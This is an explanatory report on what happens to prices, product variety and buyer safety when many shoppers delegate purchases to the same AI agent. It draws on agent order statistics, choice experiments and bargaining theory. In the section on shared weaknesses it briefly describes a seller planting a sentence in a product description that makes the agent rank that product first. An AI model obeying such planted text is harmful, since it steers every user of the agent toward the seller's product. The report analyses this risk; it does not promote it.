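# Market effects when many buyers delegate their choices to the same AI agent

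## What does it mean for many buyers to share one AI agent, and how common is it?

A shopping agent is an AI system that recommends, selects, negotiates or pays for goods on a buyer's behalf. The buyer describes a need in ordinary language, such as a quiet vacuum cleaner for about $200, and the agent searches stores, compares products, and either reports back or places the order. Every agent has an operator, the company that runs it and sets its instructions, its access to sellers and its sources of income. It also has an underlying AI model, which reads the product pages and works out an answer. OpenAI operates ChatGPT, Google operates Gemini, and Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026.

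A company whose AI agent has millions of users may be able to know who is about to buy, place their orders, and tell a manufacturer that 10,000 of them will go elsewhere unless it lowers its price. Long before AI agents, strangers could read the same magazine review and buy the same washing machine, but the reviewer could do none of these things. The effects on prices, the range of goods that sell and the safety of buyers depend on how much people delegate to the agent and on what exactly they have in common.

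### Degrees of delegation

Buyers delegate least when an agent only recommends products. The French competition authority's study of AI agents, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), found that users in France could already get product suggestions from an agent but could not yet buy through one.

A selecting agent goes further and chooses one item. In autumn 2026, Visa tested 22 such agents, sending each on 15 shopping trips for a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance, but stopping before real payment. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or didn't ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same shopping season,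 adds that the agent still decided on a purchase in 54% of the failed trips.

Price negotiation by agents seems to be further off. Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* (2026), the press release accompanying the French opinion, describes bargaining over prices as something agents might do as their role grows. Agents can already make payments. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard, so that an agent can complete a transaction within limits the customer sets.

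Shoppers can let an agent choose a product without letting it pay, or let it pay without letting it choose. A shopper who buys whatever the agent lists first has delegated nearly all of the decision, even if they type in the card number by hand, while one who picks the exact vacuum cleaner and leaves only the checkout to the agent has delegated very little. Statistics on agent orders count only purchases where the agent handled the checkout, so they miss shoppers who let an agent choose and then pay themselves. Delegating the choice is probably much more common than delegating the checkout, since Wahba gives survey figures in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

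### Three separate effects

Suppose 10,000 people want a vacuum cleaner. Four models would suit them about equally well, and each costs $200.

If all 10,000 use one agent, its operator could offer the whole batch of orders to whichever of the four manufacturers cuts its price most. This is pooled bargaining, in which one agent uses the combined purchases of its users as leverage over sellers. Someone has to decide to bargain this way, and the threat to take the orders elsewhere is credible only if the operator can actually move them from one manufacturer to another.

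Buyers who share an AI agent can make similar choices without coordinating. For example, the agent might answer 10,000 separate requests and recommend the same vacuum cleaner in 7,000 of them because it weighs reviews and prices the same way every time. The manufacturer may then find that its sales hold up when it raises the price. Experiments can measure how similar real agents' choices are.

Buyers who share an agent also share its weaknesses, so a single error or exploit can affect all of them. Suppose a seller finds a sentence that makes the agent rank a product first when it is added to the product's description. If 10,000 buyers read the description themselves, the sentence would have to fool each of them, but if they share the agent, the seller can use the same trick on all of them until the operator fixes the fault.

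Any of these can occur without the others. An operator could negotiate 5% off everything in a department store while its users buy different things. Two rival agents could favor the same vacuum cleaner even though neither operator can commit the other's orders to a seller. A flaw in a payment system could expose people whose purchases have nothing in common. Evidence that agents choose alike therefore does not show that their users will get discounts.

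### What buyers can have in common

Pooled bargaining needs a shared operator, or operators who act together, because someone must be able to commit the orders. Users of one operator also share its access to stores. If a retailer blocks the operator, all the operator's users lose access to that retailer on the same day.

Buyers can share an underlying model without knowing it. Autorité de la concurrence notes that a company can build an agent on another company's model, and that several cloud providers offer open-source models for this purpose. The agent's developer then depends on the model's supplier, both technically and by contract. A careful shopper might consult two competing apps for independent advice and get recommendations from the same model, with the same blind spots. But supplying the model does not by itself let its maker control where orders go, so sharing a model can produce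 correlated choices and common weaknesses without creating bargaining power.

Operators add default instructions to the model. An operator might tell its agent to prefer products with at least four stars and next-day delivery, and every user who keeps that setting will see a similar shortlist. Two agents with the same model can choose differently if their operators instruct them differently, and a user who states unusual preferences may get different results from other users. Defaults are therefore the easiest kind of sharing for a user to undo, at least where the operator allows it. The agent itself can also be a default. Large technology companies build theirs into phones, browsers and messaging services, an advantage that the Autorité de la concurrence thinks newcomers will find expensive to match.

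Agents can also share the information they read and the rules by which they trade. A commerce protocol is a standard way for a store to pass its checkout to an agent. OpenAI has the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google has the Universal Commerce Protocol. If many agents draw on one product feed, a store missing from it is invisible to all of them, whatever their models, and a wrong price in the feed misleads them all. The agents may still choose differently among the products that appear.

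### Some terms from economics

Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity sold falls when the price rises by one percent. If a 10% price rise cuts a manufacturer's sales from 1,000 vacuum cleaners to 800, the elasticity is 2. High elasticity holds prices down because a seller who raises them loses too many customers. Whether agents raise or lower elasticity therefore strongly affects what their users pay.

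Buyer power is the ability of a buyer or group of buyers to get better terms than a small buyer would. For example, a chain that orders 10,000 vacuum cleaners pays $170 each, while a corner shop pays $200. Monopsony is the narrower case of a market in which one buyer is large enough to lower the price by buying less, as when a cannery takes 900 tonnes of fish instead of 1,000 and the price drops from $500 a tonne to $450. The chain can get its discount and still buy as much as before, or more, whereas the cannery leaves 100 tonnes unbought that somebody would have sold at a price it could afford. Pooled bargaining normally involves buyer power, and would become monopsony only if the operator held back purchases to push the price down.

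Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price paid. Someone who values the vacuum cleaner at $250 and pays $200 has a surplus of $50. A discount to $170 raises the surplus to $80 if the discount reaches the buyer.

The concentration index, or HHI, is the sum of squared market shares, and equals 1 when a single product or firm has the whole market. Four vacuum cleaners with a quarter of sales each give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one of them takes 70% and the others 10% each, the index rises to 0.52. (Competition authorities often work in percentages, which puts the maximum at 10,000.)

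### How much shopping goes through agents

Statistics on AI shopping from late November 2026, the busiest time of the year for American online stores, look contradictory mostly because they count different things. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a company that screens online orders for fraud, separates people who click through to a store from an AI assistant, purchases in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed itself.

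Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday was 91% higher than the year before. Visits from AI sources were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. This increase need not mean that AI persuades people to buy, because someone who has already discussed a purchase with a chatbot is likely to be closer to buying than someone who arrives from social media. These visits also came from human shoppers, who followed a link and completed any purchase themselves.

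AI assistants still account for a small share of retailers' web traffic. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts the share at less than 1%. Autorité de la concurrence puts it at less than 5% for e-commerce sites, with estimates of 20% to 25% by 2030.

The numbers are much bigger if they include every purchase in which AI had some part. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that before the season, the software company Salesforce projected that AI would "drive" $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global spending over Cyber Week, about a fifth. "Drive" is a vague term, and the same article puts agents' own share of transactions below 1%.

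It is hard to tell how far below. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put the share at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. 凤凰网, citing the technology site The Next Web, reported 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Its share of transactions is about 25 times Manic's share of orders. Without knowing which stores Manic's ratio covers, we can only check whether its size is plausible.

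FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agent purchases in data from the payments company Stripe reached a rate of more than $1 billion a year over the Black Friday weekend, or roughly $2.7 million a day. Adobe counted $13.1 billion of American online spending on Black Friday, so Stripe's agent purchases come to about 0.02% of it, close to Manic's ratio. But Stripe sees only the payments it handles. Muse alone passed 10 million users in about six weeks, according to 凤凰网, and about a quarter of them shop with it, at around $200 an order. If each of those 2.5 million people had bought just once, they would have spent $500 million, or about $12 million a day. One in 6,150 may well be too low for online shopping as a whole, but by every count, agents still place less than one order in a hundred.

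On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders during Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly.

### Which agents place the orders

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to Autorité de la concurrence. In its press release, the authority says that a handful of operators have the vast majority of users, which suggests that the figure is a share of users. The figure covers agents for all purposes, including writing and programming, and predates Muse.

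Among agents that actually buy things the ranking looks quite different. Trade reports say that Muse placed 53% of agent orders, and that number comes from Forter's count:

| Agent | Share of agent orders, Nov 23–29, 2026 | Share, Sep 1–Nov 29, 2026 | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | Store's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | 15% | Store's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | Protocol |
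| Instinct | 6% | 8% | Store's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | Store's own pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | Protocol |

The count covers only merchants on Forter's network, and the week includes Black Friday but ends before Cyber Monday. Combining the shares of OpenAI's two agents gives a concentration index of about 0.36 for that week, slightly higher than three equal firms would produce. Anthropic does not appear in the list.

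So agent buying is concentrated, but the market is very small. If agents place 0.4% of all orders, which is the generous estimate, Muse places about 0.2%, which gives it little leverage over a large retailer. But leverage depends on an agent's share of a particular seller's sales, so it may affect some industries sooner. Flights, travel and lodging made up over 40% of agent spending in the first half of November, according to Stripe data reported by FinWave Japan. Muse's lead is also very recent. Forter first detected Muse in the week of September 21, and a ranking that changed so much in ten weeks could change again.

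The way agents buy changed around the time Muse arrived. In early September, only 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through a store's own pages, with the agent browsing, filling in forms and paying much as a person would. By late November, the share was 80%. For now, shared protocols matter less than one might have expected, and much depends on whether retailers tolerate software that operates their websites.

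### Which retailers admit outside agents

凤凰网 reports that the firm Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands would not let an AI assistant complete a purchase. Amazon has blocked Muse and has taken another operator, Perplexity, to court. EBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict what agents can do. Best Buy disclaims responsibility for a digital agent's mistakes in its terms, which leaves the risk with its customers.

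Other retailers give agents partial access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes QVC, which allows agents to complete purchases, and Tapestry, which sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Walmart has tried to admit agents while keeping its direct relationship with customers. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reports that Walmart had also admitted Muse by Black Friday, through its Agent Gateway.

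These decisions limit what a shared agent can do for its users, since its operator cannot credibly offer to move orders to a store that will not accept them. In one case, Muse tried to buy windshield wipers from AutoZone, failed, and after 17 hours suggested that the user order them on Amazon. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, which supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, according to an estimate that Wahba cites. People who rely on that assistant share an agent, so their choices can be correlated and they are exposed to the same weaknesses. But Amazon is also a seller, so it has little reason to use their combined purchases to bargain down its own prices.

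## Do copies of one agent buy the same things?

Copies of one AI agent buy the same product more often than they would by chance, but in most tests they still spread their purchases over several products. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different purchases. Stores may also show each shopper a different page. To find out how often two users would get the same vacuum cleaner, for example, researchers run one agent many times and count what it buys.

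### A mock store with eight products

The most detailed counts come from Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online store called ACES and stocked it with real Amazon listings, eight in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. On each run, the agent received a screenshot of products in a grid of two rows and four columns and put one in the cart. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and instructed it to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". The agent could not open product pages, so it had to choose from the screenshot alone.

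To measure each product's share of purchases, the researchers ran each category 1,000 times, changing only the positions of the products. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch on 45% of runs, whereas GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it on about 25%. An agent choosing at random would have bought each watch 12.5% of the time. Some products never sold, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers. If an agent never buys a stapler in 1,000 runs, its true rate of buying that stapler is almost certainly below 0.5%.

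Newer models have superseded all three. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reaches the same broad conclusions, that different models choose differently and that purchases may concentrate on a few sellers. Those models are now out of date too. The 45% is therefore an example of how far a model can lean toward one product, and it probably doesn't describe the agents people shop with today.

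### What moves the agents' choices

In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of each category's page. They changed the positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews at random, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way of analyzing choices, which gives every product a score:

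score = position + labels + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + a constant for the product

The scores determine how likely the agent is to buy each product:

chance of buying product j = exp(score of j) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all eight products

If one product's score is 0.7 higher than another's, the agent is about twice as likely to buy it. A gap of 1.6 makes it about five times as likely. The fitted coefficients imply these changes in score:

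| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +1.22 | +1.05 | +0.34 |
| First column instead of fourth | −0.30 | +1.12 | −0.26 |
| Second column instead of fourth | +0.56 | +0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column instead of fourth | +0.42 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| "Overall Pick" label | +1.06 | +0.80 | +1.90 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
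| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +0.49 | +0.83 | +0.54 |
| Twice as many reviews | +0.29 | +0.51 | +0.35 |
| Price 10% higher | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.21 |

All three agents lean toward products that are cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as a sensible shopper might. They also respond to a product's position on the page, which is harder to defend. All three favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude Sonnet 4's chance of buying it about fivefold, from 4.5%. Rewording a product's title could also shift its share.

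Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened the effect of position in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list instead of screenshots, the kind of data a store might send through a commerce protocol. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to buy a product at the top as the same product at the bottom.

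Copies of an agent tend to favor the same positions on a page. This makes their purchases more alike if the store shows every shopper the same page, and less alike if it arranges the page differently for each shopper. If the eight products were identical, the fitted coefficients imply that two copies of GPT-4.1 looking at the same page would buy the same item 21% of the time, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would do so 18% of the time. If the page were shuffled separately for each copy, the figure would be 12.5%. ACES shuffled the page before every run, so its product shares probably understate how alike copies would choose in a store with a fixed ranking.

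### When the model changes

Allouah and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which Google replaced with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash while they were writing up their work. They tested the new version on the same products, and some of the bestsellers changed. The bestselling office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the bestselling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa lost 25 percentage points of share and Kenmore lost 26. The model also went from slightly favoring products in the bottom row to clearly favoring those in the top row.

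A model's choices can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran their choice experiment in early August 2025 and repeated it in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost exactly as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had roughly doubled.

Users of a shared agent can all switch brands on the day its operator installs a new model, even if the products, the prices and the users' own tastes haven't changed. Shoppers who choose for themselves rarely switch at the same time, because they have different reasons for switching.

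### The chance that two buyers match

The concentration index is also the chance that two buyers get the same product if each draws independently according to the same shares. The chance that both get a given product is its share squared, and the index is the sum of these squares over all products.

The table gives an example with two agents. Only the first row comes from ACES. The other shares are invented, because calculating the chance of a match requires all eight shares.

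| Watch | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Inspire | 45% | 25% |
| Watch 2 | 20% | 5% |
| Watch 3 | 15% | 10% |
| Watch 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Watch 5 | 5% | 20% |
| Watch 6 | 5% | 25% |
| Watch 7 | 0% | 5% |
| Watch 8 | 0% | 0% |

The chance that two users of agent A get the same watch is 0.45² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.28. For two users of agent B it is 0.19. If one buyer uses A and the other uses B, we multiply the two shares in each row instead of squaring, then add the results, which gives 0.17. Two users of A are therefore more likely to get different watches than the same one, even though 45% of A's orders are for the Inspire. The chance of a match would be at least 24.6% however the other 55% of A's orders were divided among the remaining seven watches.

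Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, so their study can't show whether people's choices would match less often than the agents' did. The nearest comparison is in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and had 30 people make 50 choices each between pairs of products. Ratings shifted the people's choices by 5 percentage points, and prices shifted them by 9.4. The same kinds of cues shifted some agents' choices by more than 90 points. One model, o4 Mini, favored the higher-rated product by 81 points.

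Suppose that two products are equally attractive apart from their ratings, and that the lean is the difference between the chances of buying the higher-rated and the lower-rated one. Then o4 Mini buys the higher-rated product about 91% of the time, and two copies agree 83% of the time (0.906² + 0.094²). People with a 5-point lean would buy it 52.5% of the time and agree about 50% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. The human figure is probably too low for real shopping, where people also agree because of brand names, looks and what their friends own, but these influences would have to add a lot of agreement to bring it up to 83%.

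### Agreement between different agents

*Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026), published in November 2026 by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports a test of four agents: Muse, Instinct, Grok Bot and Dots. When one agent picked a product, at least one of the other three picked it too 73% of the time. All four had the same top pick in nearly a quarter of cases. The test was large, with 11,307 completed runs on 1,270 prompts about physical products and software. But it is an investor's study, produced with a company whose customers include Nvidia and Google, and it serves as advice to businesses on how to sell to agents.

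The 73% is higher than the rate at which any two agents agree, because a pick counts as a match if any of the three other agents also makes it. If both figures describe top picks, all three other agents match about 24% of the time, and one or two of them match another 49% of the time. Any two agents would then agree on between 40% and 57% of requests, which is still a lot given that they could, in principle, choose from everything on sale.

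In practice the agents look at much less. Muse, the only one of the four that fully shows its research, usually starts with Meta's own catalog and takes at most 50 options from it. When it also browses the web, it opens three product pages on average. Moore and Moore infer that the other agents search about as narrowly, and expect them to search more widely eventually.

A wider search might not bring more variety, though. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents choose freight carriers. The agents converged on a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a track record, because they all had the same preferences. Showing them more candidates raised average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43, presumably because a longer list is more likely to include the carrier that every agent would favor.

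The agents in the Andreessen Horowitz test also had similar preferences about where to buy. When two retailers charged the same price, they chose the one with the better return policy 86% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). They recommended a more trusted seller over a cheaper one in 72% of 275 comparisons.

Models give similar answers even when there is no store to look at. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. When Parikh asked for the name of a running shoe brand, most answers were Nike, but when Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common answer was Brooks. The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from the market leader to a smaller or more specialized brand. On questions that called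 for a choice or recommendation, the most common brand made up between 60% and 69% of the answers on average, so two answers drawn at random would match at least 36% of the time.

In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, a theoretical paper without new data, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) suggest that models from competing companies share a preference for Brooks because of overlapping training text, similar designs and related training methods. Parikh examined three families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Most of the shift came during preference optimization, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. This stage moved the picks 11 to 24 percentage points toward the brands that the 102 models favor, although the training data hardly mentioned brands. Other AI models had helped decide which answers counted as better, and in one family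 the picks moved 8 points toward the brands favored by the model that judged the answers. Parikh suspects that such judges are the source of the shared preference but does not claim to have shown it.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of real assistants, found, however, that asking the same assistant the same shopping question again often produced answers with different products. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the products in Gemini's answers overlapped by only 0.287 on average, and those in ChatGPT's by 0.178. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of Google's AI Overview.

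These results conflict less than they seem to. Parikh counted brands, and an agent that always recommends Brooks can still name a different Brooks shoe each time. A list can also change from run to run while the favorite stays the same. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each included their favorite brand among their top five in 70% to 76% of answers. Conversely, Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), which follows the recommendations of seven model configurations, found that the software tool npm came up in all 42 answers about package managers but was never the first choice. Whether purchases are correlated depends on which item each agent buys, and lists are only a rough guide to that.

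### What the user tells the agent

Most of these tests didn't tell the agents anything about the shopper's tastes, so they probably exaggerate how similar real users' purchases would be. Moore and Moore asked agents to choose between two hairdryers, the Shark FlexStyle and the more expensive Dyson Airwrap. When given no details about the user, the agents chose the Shark in 91% of runs. They chose the Dyson in 51% of runs for a user with fine or color-treated hair and in 88% for a user who needed the dryer every day.

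By the same sum of squares, two users who give no details get the same hairdryer 84% of the time. The figure falls to 50% for two users who both mention fine hair, but only to 79% for two who both mention daily use. If half of all users give no details and half mention daily use, the two hairdryers split the market almost evenly. So a stated need can make groups of users buy differently from each other while leaving each group nearly as uniform as before.

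Something similar happened in ACES when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and said that the user was price sensitive. The price coefficient rose from about 1.7 to 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 1.6 to 9.2 for GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" label, which had strongly attracted both, no longer had a detectable effect. The fitted model also explained the agents' choices better, which suggests that agents shopping from the same page would pick the same product more often for two price-sensitive users than for two users who had stated no preferences.

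How people phrase a request may also matter. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found that versions of GPT, Gemini and Perplexity all named the same top brand on 42% of queries that described a problem, compared with 60% to 64% on other kinds of query. The sample of problem queries was small, so the true figure could be as high as 56%.

According to Moore and Moore, real agents begin by checking what they have stored about the user's preferences. This could lead them to buy different things for users who send identical requests, but neither ACES nor Parikh's experiment measures this effect, because neither included personal context. People with unusual tastes may benefit least from stored preferences. Reusens and colleagues cite research in which models followed assigned preferences less reliably when those preferences were uncommon.

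### Agreement on a mistake

If agents choose the Shark 91% of the time, it may be the better buy for most people, and independent experts might choose it just as often. Or the agents may all be making the same mistake. Product shares would look the same in both cases, so an experiment needs a choice with a known right answer to tell them apart.

In one ACES test, eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to buy it on 9% of runs. In another, one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to buy it on 29% of runs and GPT-4.1 on 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always bought it. In some failed runs, the agent noticed the better offer but dismissed it as a display error. It's unclear from the failure rates whether the copies that failed all bought the same wrong listing, although GPT-4.1's tendency to choose listings near the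 top left corner makes that plausible.

A newer test, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs that included an obviously fake deal. The models bought it 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did, so a buyer's safety depended heavily on which model the agent used.

Mistakes are harder to identify when the requests are realistic. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gave 150 real requests for laptop advice to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 and compared each suggestion with a reference laptop. The models rarely suggested a laptop from the same series as the reference. But a blind comparison clearly favored the reference in only about 10% of trials for either model, so most of the different suggestions were not obviously worse.

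The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company has disclosed any connection between the two models. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily solve this problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, but it used only 46 questions, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

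A second opinion helps a careful shopper less when agents tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%, even though nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one of the 15. These figures come from legal questions, and those for shopping could be quite different. Suppose that two agents each pick a bad vacuum cleaner 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, and when one is wrong, the other's disagreement will usually warn the shopper. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement will reassure the shopper.

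## When does pooling purchases in one agent lower prices?

Pooling purchases lowers prices when losing the whole group would cost the seller more per unit than losing one buyer, or when the agent can credibly threaten to move its users' orders to a rival. Otherwise, the group may pay the same price as a single buyer. Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argues that AI agents combine their users' bargaining power as they take over decisions that people used to make separately. But economic models of buyer groups show that a bigger order can leave the buyers' bargaining position unchanged or weaken it.

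### What each side loses if talks fail

The price two sides agree on depends largely on what each would have without a deal. Suppose ten shoppers each want one unit of a product worth $20 to them, and only one seller makes it. The seller's first unit costs $1 to make, the second $2, and so on up to $10 for the tenth, perhaps because later units require overtime. Suppose also that buyer and seller always split the gains from a deal equally.

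A shopper who bargains alone is bargaining over the tenth unit, because the seller expects to serve the other nine shoppers anyway. That unit is worth $20 to the shopper and would cost the seller $10, so a deal creates a gain of $10. The two split the gain equally, which makes the price $15. Every shopper who bargains alone is in this position, so all ten pay $15.

If five shoppers bargain together, a breakdown saves the seller the cost of the last five units, which is 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10, or $40. The five units are worth $100 to the group, so the gain is $60. The group keeps $30 of that and pays $70, or $14 each. A group of all ten bargains over units that are worth $200 and cost $55. It pays $127.50, or $12.75 each. In general:

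price per unit = (value per unit + average cost the seller avoids if talks fail) ÷ 2

The group gets a discount because its order includes units that are cheap to make, and the seller has more profit to lose on those. With other costs, the same formula gives quite different results:

| Shoppers bargaining together | Costs rise from $1 to $10 | Every unit costs $5 | Costs fall from $10 to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
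| 1 | $15.00 | $12.50 | $10.50 |
| 5 | $14.00 | $12.50 | $11.50 |
| 10 | $12.75 | $12.50 | $12.75 |

If every unit costs the seller $5 to make, the size of the group doesn't affect the price. If each additional unit costs less to make than the one before, the group pays more per unit than a lone shopper, because the lone shopper bargains over only the last and cheapest unit.

Now suppose that every unit costs $5 and that a rival seller would leave each shopper with a surplus of $10. A shopper whose talks fail no longer goes home with nothing. The deal is worth only $20 − $5 − $10, or $5, more than no deal. The seller gets half of that on top of its cost, so the price falls to $7.50. One shopper with a good alternative therefore pays much less than ten shoppers without one. (In some bargaining theories the seller only has to match the rival's offer, which would put the price at $10. That is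 still well below $12.50.)

A threat to switch brands lowers the price only if the seller believes it. If the seller knows that the shopper will never switch, it can ignore the rival and charge $12.50 again. The number of orders may still matter, because no manufacturer will spend time haggling with one person over one vacuum cleaner. A batch of 10,000 orders could get the operator a meeting, but the operator would still need a credible threat to switch.

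### Why big buyers don't always get discounts

In *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, Chipty and Snyder (1999) show that merging strengthens buyers' bargaining position if each extra unit adds less to the supplier's surplus than the one before, as in the example with rising costs, and weakens it if each extra unit adds more. Using advertising revenue, they estimated that suppliers of cable television channels were in the second situation. They concluded that cable operators were merging to become more efficient, since merging would not have helped them bargain with the channels.

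The rule also holds fairly well when people bargain for real money. In *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (2007), Normann, Ruffle and Snyder had 72 people trade in a laboratory over 60 rounds. In each market, one seller faced two small buyers who wanted one unit each and a large buyer who wanted two. Each unit was worth 100 points, and buyers made bids that the seller could only accept or reject.

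When each additional unit cost the seller more, large buyers bid 12% less per unit than small ones, or 14% less counting only accepted bids. When costs were constant or falling, large and small buyers bid almost the same. The theory correctly predicted when discounts would appear but greatly overestimated their size. It predicted bids of 37.5 points per unit from the large buyer and 60 from the small buyers, a discount of more than a third.

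A large buyer also depends more on its seller. If talks break down over 10,000 vacuum cleaners, the operator has to find another 10,000 elsewhere, which may be harder than finding one. *Buyer Power and Mutual Dependency in a Model of Negotiations*, by Inderst and Montez, studies bargaining in which both sides can adjust their other trades after a breakdown. In its model, a larger buyer pays less per unit if buyers have enough bargaining power, and more if they have very little.

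Pooling the same number of users in one AI agent could therefore lower prices a lot in one market and not at all in another. When a factory is near capacity, each additional unit costs more to make, so buyers should do better as a group than separately. A software company can supply another 10,000 downloads at almost no extra cost each, so order size alone should get users little or no discount.

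### Committing to one seller

A group can get a better price from competing sellers by promising to buy everything from one of them. *Buyer groups as strategic commitments* (Dana, 2012) shows that this can work even for a small group whose members have different tastes, and that these differences give the group its bargaining power.

Suppose two manufacturers, A and B, make vacuum cleaners at a cost of $100 each and can quote every shopper a separate price. Five shoppers value A's machine at $200 and B's at $170, and five others value them the other way round. If they shop separately, A can charge the five who prefer its machine $130, because B's machine would be no better a deal for them even at $100. B can do the same with the other five, so everyone pays $130.

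If the ten shoppers promise to buy a single brand, ten machines from either A or B are worth $1,850 to the group. A slightly lower price then wins all ten orders, so competition drives the price down to about $100. Five shoppers get the machine they prefer for $30 less. The other five also save $30 but get a machine worth $30 less to them, so they break even. The group gains $150 overall, but half of its members have little reason to stick to the agreement.

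*Group Buying Commitment and Sellers' Competitive Advantages* (Chen and Li, 2013) finds that committing to one seller helps a group when the competing products are of similar quality. If one product is much better, its seller is less likely to believe the group's threat to buy the other.

Without the commitment, forming a group may even hurt buyers. *On the Unprofitability of Buyer Groups When Sellers Compete* (Jeon and Menicucci, 2018) models two sellers of similar products and a group that cannot commit to excluding either of them. Grouping makes no difference if each extra unit costs the sellers the same as the last or less, and it leaves the buyers worse off if each extra unit costs more. Rising costs helped the group in the first example, but they hurt it here because the sellers compete. When buyers are separate, a seller can try to win them from its rival one at a time, which takes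 only a little extra output. To win the whole group, it would have to expand a lot at rising cost, so each seller has less reason to make a generous offer. The loss to buyers depends on assuming that the sellers settle on the outcome that suits them best when several are possible.

Jeon and Menicucci also cite evidence that hospitals able to restrict which drugs their doctors prescribe got bigger discounts than large pharmacy chains, which could not.

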